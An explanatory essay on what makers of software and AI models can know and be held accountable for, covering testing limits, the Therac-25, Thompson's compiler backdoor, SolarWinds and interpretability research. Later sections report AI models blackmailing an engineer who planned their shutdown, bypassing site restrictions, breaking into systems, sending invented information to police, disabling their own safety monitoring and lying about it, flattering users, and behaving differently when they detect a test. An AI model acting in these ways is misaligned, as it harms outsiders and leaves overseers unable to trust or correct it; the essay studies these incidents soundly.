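Programmers can also hide faults on purpose. In the Underhanded C Contest, entrants write programs that look harmless to other programmers but do something malicious, such as miscounting votes. Network equipment made by Juniper contained a back door for years, even though experts had reviewed the product.

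Even someone who understood a program's code perfectly would need to know where and how it runs to predict what it does. Many programs use the time of day to generate random numbers, so the same code gives different results at noon and at one o'clock. Most also rely on libraries, which are collections of code that other people wrote. A new version of a library can change what a program does even if the program's own code stays the same.

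According to Shape of Code's *source code discovery skipping over the legal complications* (2020), reading the source is still probably the fastest way to answer a specific question, such as whether certain inputs can trigger a certain behaviour or whether a program uses a patented method. A legal team with a narrow question can therefore gain a lot from the code, but finding out everything the program might do is much harder.

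### Running the program

Dijkstra's university had a computer with a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers (numbers written with 27 ones and zeros). There were 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of them over its working life, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so all of them had to be right. Dijkstra concluded that testing can "show the presence of bugs, but never [...] their absence".

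Computers are much faster now, but they also handle longer numbers. There are 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of 64-bit numbers, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Testing every pair at a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years.

| What to test | Possible inputs | Time at a billion tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| The lender's income rule, with two amounts below €100,000 in whole cents | 10¹⁴ | 28 hours |
| Dijkstra's multiplier | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 208 days |
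| A program that takes two 64-bit numbers | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²² years |

*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that Dijkstra's maxim is not strictly true if a program has few enough inputs to try them all. The lender could test its income rule this way if it had an independent way to compute the right answers. Regehr objects in *Exhaustive Testing is Not a Proof of Correctness* that even a complete set of tests cannot prove a program correct, because the processor and operating system have faults of their own, which may appear only in certain states, and a physical disturbance will sooner or later change a result.

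Testers usually have to choose a sample of inputs, and a random sample can easily miss a rare fault. In 1994 a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions slightly wrong because a table inside the chip lacked five entries. Intel estimated that the fault affected about one random division in nine billion. A tester who tried a billion random divisions would have had roughly a 10 per cent chance of finding it.

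Reading the code helps a tester choose better inputs. If a programmer types "more than" instead of "at least" in the lender's rule, the result changes for only about one in 30 million of the pairs in the table. But a tester who sees the comparison in the code will try an income of exactly three times the repayments. Computer scientists call this white-box testing, as opposed to black-box testing, which uses only inputs and outputs.

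The same approach would help with the insulin pump if a programmer had written its dosing rule. A special instruction for patients with both a fever and a slow pulse would be visible in the code, and an expert witness could say that any competent tester would have tried that combination. If the code treated a range of pulse rates identically, one test could cover the whole range. A learned model may contain no such special instruction.

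### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and three patients died. Kroll and colleagues cite it as an example of a device that regulators approved because they accepted the manufacturer's claims.

Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner investigated the Therac-25 accidents in a 1993 article. Earlier models had independent safeguards that physically prevented a dangerous beam, but AECL relied more on software in the Therac-25. The company's safety analysis left out software errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. After a patient in Washington State suffered burns, AECL told the hospital that no malfunction of the machine could have caused them.

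In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays, noticed that the patient needed electrons and quickly corrected the entry. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software failed to register a change made during that time. The machine combined settings for the two treatments and gave the patient an enormous overdose. A second patient in Tyler suffered the same kind of accident three weeks later.

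The hospital's physicist and the operator then practised typing the entries until they could reproduce the error. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until the physicist told them that typing speed mattered. The engineers knew how the machine was built and had tested it, but they had not treated typing speed as an input. People later found the same software error in an older model, where physical safeguards had kept it from hurting anyone.

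### What no checker can do

Better tools cannot fully solve these problems. A checker is a program that examines other programs and reports whether they have a certain fault, and mathematicians have proved that no checker can do this for every program.

The best-known result is Alan Turing's, from the 1930s, on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually finish on a given input or run for ever. Suppose a checker could always do this correctly. A programmer could then write a second program that reads the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. The second program runs for ever if the checker's output is "finishes", and stops if the output is "runs for ever".

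When the contrary program is given its own text as input, it does the opposite of whatever the checker predicts. The checker is therefore wrong about at least one program, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every property of what programs do, except trivial ones that all programs have or that none have. For example, no checker can detect discrimination in every lending program. For any program P, a programmer could write a lending program that first runs P and, if P finishes, approves all men and refuses all women. This lending program discriminates only if P finishes, so a checker that could always detect discrimination could also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

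Desai concludes from these limits that publishing algorithms may create an illusion of clarity, and that the idea of testing an algorithm to show that it does not discriminate is "unworkable". Desai and Kroll developed this argument against relying on disclosed source code in a 2017 article, *Trust But Verify*.

Their warning is sound if a legislator expects a universal tool that can certify any company's code as fair. But the theorems rule out much less than the word "unworkable" suggests. They concern all possible programs, including ones written to defeat the checker, so they do not prevent anyone from analyzing a particular program. For example, the lender's written rule cannot treat men and women with the same finances differently, because it uses only income, repayments and past defaults.

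A checker can also be useful if it sometimes returns "don't know". A regulator could accept only programs that pass the checker, and leave companies to rewrite the others. Besides, courts rarely need certainty. If changing only an applicant's sex changes the decision, that is strong evidence of discrimination, although a thousand unchanged decisions would not prove its absence.

The theorems also assume unlimited memory. A real computer's memory is limited, so someone could in principle check every state the computer can be in, but this would usually take even longer than testing every pair of 64-bit numbers. In practice, people who demand source code are more likely to find that readers overlook things, as with Heartbleed, or that there are too many inputs to try, as with the multiplier.

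### Proving a property for every input

Dijkstra's solution was to write a program so that people could prove things about it, instead of treating it as a finished object. His paper *On the reliability of programs* proposes that programmers restrict themselves to "intellectually manageable programs", whose operation they can justify without excessive reasoning.

A short example from his notes shows how one argument can cover every input. A program stores two numbers, r and d, and r is at least 0 but less than d. It then carries out two instructions:

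1. Halve d.
2. If the new d is no larger than r, subtract it from r.

After step 1, r is less than twice the new d. If r is less than the new d, step 2 changes nothing and the original condition still holds. Otherwise r is at least d but less than twice d, so subtracting d leaves a number that is at least 0 and less than d. The condition 0 ≤ r < d is therefore an invariant. For example, if r is 13 and d is 16, the program ends with r at 5 and d at 8, but a programmer can know that the condition will hold without trying this or any other pair.

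Verification applies this kind of reasoning to software, usually with a computer checking each step of the proof. Some programming languages rule out certain errors. In a memory-safe language, a program can't read beyond the text it received, so the Heartbleed mistake is impossible. Kroll describes how engineers in safety-critical fields start from invariants, which are conditions that must always hold. For example, moving a pilot's control must always move the corresponding surface of the plane, so engineers may install several motors in case one fails.

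Even a proof about the lender's rule depends on its assumptions. The proof that asking for a larger loan can never turn a refusal into an approval assumes that numbers can be any size. But suppose the program stores amounts in cents as ordinary 32-bit numbers, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If an applicant enters repayments of €7.2 million a month, three times that amount is 2,160,000,000 cents, which is over the limit. In many programming languages the result then wraps round to a negative number, about minus €21 million. Any income is larger than that, so the applicant passes the test.

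Kroll and colleagues mention that researchers have verified entire operating systems. A well-known case is seL4, a kernel, which is the central part of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that about 8,700 lines of the kernel's code meet a formal specification for every input. Earlier use of the kernel had revealed 16 faults, and working on the proof uncovered another 144. The proof took about 20 person-years, including time spent developing tools.

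The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware, the start-up code, about 600 lines of code written directly for the processor, and the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, all worked correctly. Researchers later extended the proof to the translated code on some processors, so users of those processors no longer had to trust the compiler. The proof does not cover secrets that an attacker can infer from how long operations take, or the programs that run on the kernel. An insulin pump could use seL4 and still give an overdose, because the kernel's specification does not cover dosing.

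Kroll calls the defects in ordinary software "a choice, not an inevitability". This is fair for errors that a safer language would have prevented with little effort. It is too strong for a large program that would need a proof as laborious as seL4's, and even more so where nobody can write down what the program ought to do.

### Is this the program they wrote?

A programmer who has read and proved every line of source code may still not know what is in the finished product. The computer runs machine code, the instructions that a compiler produces from the source. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture published in 1984, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how a compiler could deceive its users:

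1. Someone changes the source code of a compiler so that it recognises the program that checks passwords. When it translates that program, it adds a back door that accepts a secret password.
2. The same person adds another change. When the compiler translates the source code of a compiler, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. After producing a new compiler from this altered source, the attacker deletes both changes from the source code.

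The source code of the compiler and the password program now looks clean, so reading all of it would not reveal the changes. But a compiler is itself a program that needs translating, so anyone who builds a new version uses the old one, which inserts the changes again.

Attackers have used a simpler method against real companies. In 2020 investigators found that intruders at SolarWinds, an American company that sells software for managing networks, had installed a program on its build system. The program replaced one source file while the company was compiling its product and put the original back afterwards. Unaware that the product no longer matched its source code, SolarWinds signed it and sent it out as a routine update, which about 18,000 customers downloaded.

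Reproducible builds make this kind of tampering easier to detect. Normally, two people who compile the same source code get slightly different files, because compilers often include details like the date or a folder name. Developers can remove these differences, so that everyone who uses the same source and tools gets exactly the same file. Independent groups can then compile the program and compare the result with the file the maker distributes. The developers of Debian, a free operating system, have worked towards reproducible builds since 2013.

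The comparison would have revealed that a file had been replaced at SolarWinds if outsiders had been able to get the source code. It does not defeat Thompson's attack if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler, because they will all get the same corrupted file. David Wheeler developed a test for this case that uses a second, unrelated compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source code. The resulting compiler then translates that source again. If the builds are reproducible and the suspect compiler is not corrupted, the final file should be identical to the suspect compiler's file. A hidden change would show up as a difference, unless the second compiler contained the same change.

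If the lender commits to its source code, as Kroll and colleagues propose, and a court later reads it, the court still needs evidence that the machine code came from that source. Reproducible builds can provide that evidence, and a zero-knowledge proof can show that the committed program produced a given decision.

### Rebuilding the source from the finished program

Compiling removes much of what helps people read a program, including comments and most of the names the programmers chose. Reverse engineers try to work backwards from the machine code. Shape of Code noted in 2020 that companies were already upset to learn that outsiders could recover "secret" formulas this way. Rebuilding an entire program took much longer than recovering a formula.

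By October 2026, hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial games, which used to take teams of volunteers years, according to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (2026). TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the task suits AI agents because a computer can check the rebuilt game against the original.

This makes secrecy less of an obstacle to transparency. *The Paradox of Source Code Secrecy* argues that trade secrecy leaves criminal defendants, among others, unable to question the software that affects them, and proposes "controlled disclosure" as a remedy. A defendant's expert who can obtain a breath-testing device may now be able to recover its code without the maker's help, although licence terms and copyright law may prevent this. The expert could not do the same with the lender's program or COMPAS if it runs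 only on computers that the company controls, because they would have no file to work from.

Rebuilt code also doesn't contain the makers' reasons. An AI tool can give a variable a sensible name, but it can only guess why a programmer chose a limit of 24 months instead of 36. A perfect match with the original doesn't show that the program is correct either, because the copy will contain the same faults. If someone had rebuilt OpenSSL from its machine code in 2013, the new source would also have lacked the length check, and a reader would still have had to notice that it was missing.

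## What do developers know about a model that learned from data?

Companies that train large language models have no specification to check most outputs against. They choose a procedure for setting the weights, run it for weeks or months, and then test the model to find out what it does. They do keep detailed records of the procedure, and they learn a great deal from the tests about how the model usually behaves.

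### The training records

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers usually train such a model in stages:

1. In pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the internet. The training program adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable.
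2. In fine-tuning, the developers continue with a much smaller set of example conversations that contain the kind of answers they want.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and a program or another model scores the attempts. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

At the end of training, the developer has the training code, a list of data sources, the settings for each stage, logs of how the errors fell over time, and the final weights, usually along with earlier saved versions. This is far more than the lender with its 48,200 weights would have on file.

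But nobody at the company has read all the data. Reading ten trillion tokens, at three-quarters of a word each, would take a person about 57,000 years at 250 words a minute without stopping. Programs can search and filter the text, but only for things somebody thought to look for. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, noticed that early versions of Claude Opus 4 sometimes referred to details of a fictional scenario from the company's own research. Transcripts of that research were on the public internet, and Anthropic had collected them with the rest of its training text.

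The records also don't show which data caused which behaviour. The direct way to find out is to leave out some of the data and train again. If the lender's network takes a minute to train, retraining it 200,000 times, with a different loan left out each time, would take 139 days. Repeating the full training of a large language model even once would be very expensive, so developers estimate the influence of their data, or give a finished model some extra training and see what changes.

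### Mistakes that came to light late

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the release. The company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the reward that limited flattery. The update had done well in the usual tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery.

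The company knew that it had added the reward, since its own staff had written it. It had not foreseen the effect.

Anthropic took longer to trace a fault in its Claude 4 models, released in May 2025. During training, it had tested how they acted in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model works as an agent in a company's email system and learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The models sometimes blackmailed him, as did other companies' models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cause was unclear at first. The researchers considered three explanations. Anthropic's training in good conduct might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, another part of the training might have encouraged it, or the training in good conduct might have had a gap.

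They now think a gap in that training was largely responsible. Nearly all of it was ordinary chat, in which the model answers a user, and it included hardly any tasks in which the model uses tools, such as an email program, to act by itself. Chat had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chat. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that in the new situations the models reverted to patterns from pretraining, including those in science fiction about dangerous AIs.

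Several experiments support this account. In one, the researchers added descriptions of tools to the old chat tasks without changing the users' requests. The tools didn't help with those requests, but the training now reduced misconduct substantially. In a related test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that it had learned good conduct partly as a habit of a character called Claude.

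Anyone at Anthropic could have looked up how much tool use the training data contained, but the company learned that this mattered only by training more models and comparing them. A regulator who read the complete training records in May 2025 would probably have missed the gap too.

### Withheld or unknown

Outsiders usually see only a small part of these records. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their main models and how they build and distribute them. The average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use their models and with what effects.

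The fall in the average score overstates how much more secretive companies became. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy. They also scored four companies for the first time, including the two with the lowest scores. Seven of the 13 companies sent in reports on their own models, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The researchers had to compile reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

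The Index measures disclosure, so a company loses the same point for keeping a figure secret as for never having worked it out. The difference matters to anyone who wants to make disclosure compulsory:

| Question | What the developer has | Likely reason for silence |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing power did the training use? | Records and bills | Secrecy |
| Which sources did the data come from? | A list | Secrecy, often because of competitors or copyright claims |
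| Do the data contain a certain person's medical records? | The files, which a program can search | Nobody has looked |
| What do people use the model for? | Logs from its own service, but none from copies that others run | Secrecy, or nobody has analysed the logs |
| Which documents made the model flatter people? | The data and the weights | No affordable method gives a reliable answer |

IBM's score is good evidence that developers are withholding much of the missing information. If IBM can satisfy 95 of the indicators, other companies could presumably satisfy most of them too, though IBM had more reason to keep track of its data because it sells its models to businesses that ask about it. A high score doesn't mean that a company understands its model, because the Index covers facts that a well-run developer can collect and includes very little from the last row of the table.

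### One prompt, eighty answers

Chatbots can give different answers to the same question. Most of this variation is deliberate, because the sampling program picks among the likely tokens at random. Developers can turn the randomness off, so that the program always takes the most probable token. Even then, the same prompt (the text a user enters) often produces different answers, though the fixed weights should make them the same.

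*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, written by Horace He of the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab and published in September 2025, traces the cause to rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. Adding 1,230 and 4 first gives 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,230 gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Real computers keep more digits, but He still found 102 different totals by adding the same eight numbers in different orders.

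Many engineers blamed the fact that the chips do thousands of calculations at once, in no fixed order. He shows that this is not the reason, because the same calculation on the same chip gives exactly the same result every time. The order of addition changes for another reason:

1. A server collects the requests that arrive at about the same time and processes them together in a batch, because this is faster.
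2. In a large batch, each processing unit can work out whole sums by itself. In a small one, some units would have nothing to do, so the software splits each sum between several units and combines the parts.
3. The rounding therefore depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment.
4. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one comes first. Every later token depends on it, so the rest of the answer may change as well.

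The company gave Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese firm Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with random sampling off. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's date of birth. For his birthplace, 992 then had "Queens, New York" and eight had "New York City".

Both are true, so this difference does no harm. But if the lender used a language model and an application were very close to the approval threshold, other customers' use of the server could determine whether it was approved.

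He's solution is to make the software add numbers in the same order for every batch size. With that change, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the best version of the new software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, added the method within weeks.

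Anyone who wants to reconstruct a decision therefore needs more than the prompt and the weights. They also need the same type of chip and the same software version and, without the fix, must know what else the server was processing at the time. An expert witness who runs a disputed prompt again and gets a different answer has not shown that the original record is false. The judges in *Quoine* could assume that B2C2's program would always return the same output for the same input, but a court can't assume this about a language model unless its operator has applied the fix.

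Rounding can affect training too. In reinforcement learning, developers often use one program to produce the model's attempts and another to adjust the weights, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model this way without correcting for the difference, the model's scores collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the lab corrected for the difference or when both programs produced exactly the same numbers.

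### Right once and right every time

Even a repeatable model has too many possible inputs to test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰, or 10⁵⁰, prompts of ten tokens. At a billion a second, testing them all would take about 3 × 10³³ years. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but current models accept prompts thousands of times longer. Testers also can't tell from the weights which inputs the model treats alike, the way they could from a program's code.

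Developers therefore test samples, usually with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) argues that ordinary benchmarks measure the most a model can do and hide how often it fails at simple things. Its own benchmark has 544 questions that people find easy. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* gives an example that shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word.

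Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When the models had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and slightly different versions of each question, the same five averaged 86 per cent.

The lower score means that the models got about 14 per cent of the questions, or roughly 76, wrong at least some of the time. A single try would reveal about 16 of them. If a model always failed the same 3 per cent, a developer could find those questions in one try, list them and warn users. Because the failures vary between tries, a correct answer today is weaker evidence about tomorrow's answer than it would be for the lender's written rule.

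These figures make the models look less reliable than they are in everyday use, because the researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Letting the models reason for longer helped far less with images than with text. Developers who know this can at least warn people not to rely on a model to read a chart or a form. Google reports that the leading models had improved a lot on the exam in the previous six months.

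### How far training carries over

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so they need to know how far good conduct in one situation carries over to others. Kutasov and colleagues tested this on older Claude models. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 chose a harmful action in three fictional dilemmas (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), then gave it different kinds of extra training.

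| Extra training | Amount of text | Harmful choices afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with the AI explaining its values | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of these examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

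A developer would have expected the training in the second row to work, because every example showed the right choice in a situation much like the test, but the rate hardly fell. Examples that also gave good reasons lowered the rate much more. Conversations in which the AI advised users did as well as the best of those examples with about a twenty-eighth of the text, even though the AI faced no dilemma and used no tools in them.

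Claude wrote the advice by drafting an answer and then revising it to fit Anthropic's "constitution", the company's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The researchers found out how much the revision mattered by leaving it out. Without it, the rate of harmful choices was 19 per cent, almost as high as with no extra training.

They also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. This cut its rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, though none of the stories were about blackmail.

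Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model directly on situations like the test makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. A regulator who saw only Sonnet 4.5's near-zero score for blackmail would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how it behaves in other situations.

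Later evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. After the company had made substantial progress on the original blackmail test, its researchers described in a follow-up agents that altered records, hid changes to code or tried to steer a human colleague. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

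The two papers are compatible. Good conduct learned in training can carry over to very different situations, as the advice to users did, but developers can't reliably predict which training will have this effect. Kutasov and colleagues repeatedly call their results surprising. They made many versions of the data and tested each one, much as a chemist might look for a drug without a theory of why it works.

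### Reading the activity inside a model

If developers could understand what a model computes internally, they might not have to guess how it will behave in a new situation. The model's weights are the same for every prompt, but its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, depend on the text it is processing. In much of the recent interpretability research, researchers try to make sense of these activations.

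*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from Anthropic that turns activations into English. It uses two copies of the model under study. One copy receives a list of activations and writes a description, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

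In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Claude Opus 4.6 completes a rhyming couplet. The tool's description included the word "rabbit" well before the model used it as the rhyme at the end of the line.

The tool is more useful for checking whether tests are realistic. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran it through the blackmail scenario. The model refused to blackmail the engineer, gave ethical reasons, and did not mention a test. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the tool's descriptions of the model's activations nevertheless included "safety evaluation context". In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of the descriptions contained such signs, but the model hardly ever mentioned a test in its written reasoning.

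This makes it harder to know how a model behaves in general. Developers sample a model's behaviour in tests to predict its behaviour elsewhere, and the prediction fails if the model acts differently when its activations mark the situation as a test. The Decoder also describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research on models that produce written reasoning before they answer. Covert misconduct became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from that reasoning, and rarer when they added such remarks.

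The English descriptions can be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even understandable, so a description could contain enough to rebuild the numbers and still include something false. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with other methods. In a separate experiment, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Agents with the tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even when they had no access to the training data. This might one day help an expert who gets a model's weights from a court but not its data. The tool needs the weights, so people who can reach a model only through a website can't use it.

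Other researchers hope to explain a network unit by unit. On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire published an essay arguing that networks look opaque mainly because people have used bad tools. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes his example, a unit in an image model that responds both to the faces of foxes and to the fronts of cars. The unit detects pointed shapes, so it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to snail shells. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 units in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using current AI tools, he now estimates that about 70 per cent of the units in a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

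Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, doubts that this gives a complete picture. A unit with a harmless main meaning might do something different in combination with others. Guaranteeing that a model won't behave harmfully requires knowing about all the combinations, so the objection is serious for that purpose, though it matters less for explaining a single refused loan. GPT-2 XL is also tiny by current standards, and nobody yet knows whether the approach works for the largest models.

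The largest companies have meanwhile lowered their ambitions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Nanda and other members of Google DeepMind's team say they have moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving specific safety problems. Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. The team there used to aim for a full understanding of how networks work, which has proved difficult. It now concentrates on research that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of misconduct and catching it as it happens. Translating activations into text has been more successful, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on it, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

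Lindsey also considers the matter urgent because much of what developers know about why a model acts as it does comes from its written reasoning, which is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out any steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's.

### What the companies found in their own logs

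Developers record what their models do in tests and in internal use, but the records are so large that evidence of misconduct can go unnoticed for months. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. It found the break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, which lists similar incidents at OpenAI, Google and Meta. Anthropic then widened its search to more than 3,000 times as many records in a later round, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

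On 9 October Anthropic published a further review of unintended actions by its models on real websites. In most cases, the model ran into a restriction or an error and worked around it instead of stopping. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that many of the tasks were unclear or impossible to complete. Anthropic considered the effects minimal. In one case, a model sent invented information to an American police department through a public form on 18 July. Anthropic had the record from that day but did not discover the incident until 28 September, 72 days later.

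Anthropic could partly explain this behaviour. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company was fixing or removing training tasks that rewarded models for getting around restrictions on their tools. A model trained on such tasks would learn to look for ways around restrictions, even in settings where its developers did not want it to. This was another training error that the company recognised only after it had affected finished models. Anthropic tentatively attributed the false police information to the model making up sample content for a practice task, and said that its view might change.

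On 20 October, OpenAI described two incidents in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents afterwards falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that the company thought the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation for it.

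OpenAI had the weights, the training data and a log of what the agent had done, but it had looked for the cause and not found it. Nobody outside the company was better placed to explain what happened. OpenAI may still find the cause, since the cases were recent and Anthropic needed months to work out why its Claude 4 models had resorted to blackmail. But a forum that questioned OpenAI in October would have had to proceed without an explanation.

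### What developers can predict

Developers can predict some things about their models very well. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it estimated how well the model would predict text, using small models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The "GPT-4 Technical Report" (2023) shows that the estimate was accurate. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems, but the report says that some abilities remained hard to predict. These forecasts concern averages over many texts or tasks, so developers cannot use them to predict the model's answer to a particular question.

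Developers can also measure how often a finished model misbehaves. Anthropic runs its test tasks hundreds or thousands of times to catch rare behaviour, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが"軽微な違反"をやりたい放題* (2026). If 1,000 runs produce no misconduct, the true rate is probably below 0.3 per cent, because a higher rate would produce misconduct in at least 95 of 100 such series. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, states that the company's monitors found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one output in 10,000, and clear dishonesty in fewer than one in 500,000.

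An insurer could work with numbers like these. A company that knows how often its model fails can set aside money for the harm, or decide that the model is not good enough for a hospital, without being able to explain any single failure. But even a low rate produces many cases when a model is heavily used. A rate of one in 10,000 would mean about 48,000 cases in a set of records as large as the one Anthropic searched. The rates also apply only while people use the model in roughly the same way as they did when the company measured the rates, and they leave out any misconduct the monitors fail to detect.

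Developers can guarantee a few properties, rather than only measure how often they hold, because ordinary software surrounds the model. Suppose the lender's program accepts only "approve" or "refuse" from a language model and discards everything else. No prompt can then produce a third result, whatever the weights. Similarly, a model on a computer without a network connection can't reach anyone's website. Programmers can check such limits like any other invariant, without understanding the model, but they have to make sure the limits are in place. In the tests behind the break-ins, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the system and the connection was live.

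## Can a maker be held to account for what it does not know?

In October 2026, OpenAI could not explain why its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. A forum could still have asked who let the agents work on the monitoring systems, what the company had tested first, and who would pay if the agents harmed an outsider. Some writers think questions like these are enough to hold a maker to account, while others think they are not enough when nobody could have predicted what the machine did.

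### The decision to use a machine

Kroll argues that whoever puts a system into use can answer for it, even without being able to explain each output. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People build a system for some purpose, and make choices and assumptions along the way.
2. Nobody puts it into use without deciding, at least informally, that it is good enough for that purpose.
3. Whoever decided this had reasons, or should have had them.
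4. A forum can examine those reasons without knowing how the system computes its outputs.
5. If the reasons were inadequate, using the system was malpractice.

Kroll concludes that inscrutability is a choice. Advertising companies, for example, can rarely say why one person saw a particular advertisement at a particular time. They still spend heavily on the software because they have measured clicks and profits and know it works for them. If they can't say how it affects other people, it is because they have chosen not to measure that.

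A forum could therefore ask the lender what it wanted its network to do, which alternatives it rejected, and how it knows the network is good enough. Kroll also objects to treating a system's harmful outputs as unforeseeable side effects, like pollution, because doing so excuses failures in advance. Doctors can't foresee every outcome either, but courts still judge whether they met a standard of care.

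Kroll wrote in 2018 that engineers can make any computer system's results reproducible if they want to, and the claim has held up well. Language models seemed to be an exception until Thinking Machines Lab traced their varying answers to rounding and fixed the problem, though its fix makes the models somewhat slower.

The argument is weaker on what counts as malpractice. Kroll counts a mistake as malpractice only if it led to a bad outcome that more responsible behaviour would have avoided, but concedes that hardly anyone had yet worked out what behaviour would be responsible enough. Suppose the insulin pump company tested its model on thousands of patient records, none of which combined a fever with a slow pulse. Without a standard for how much testing is enough, a forum can hear the company's reasons but has trouble judging them.

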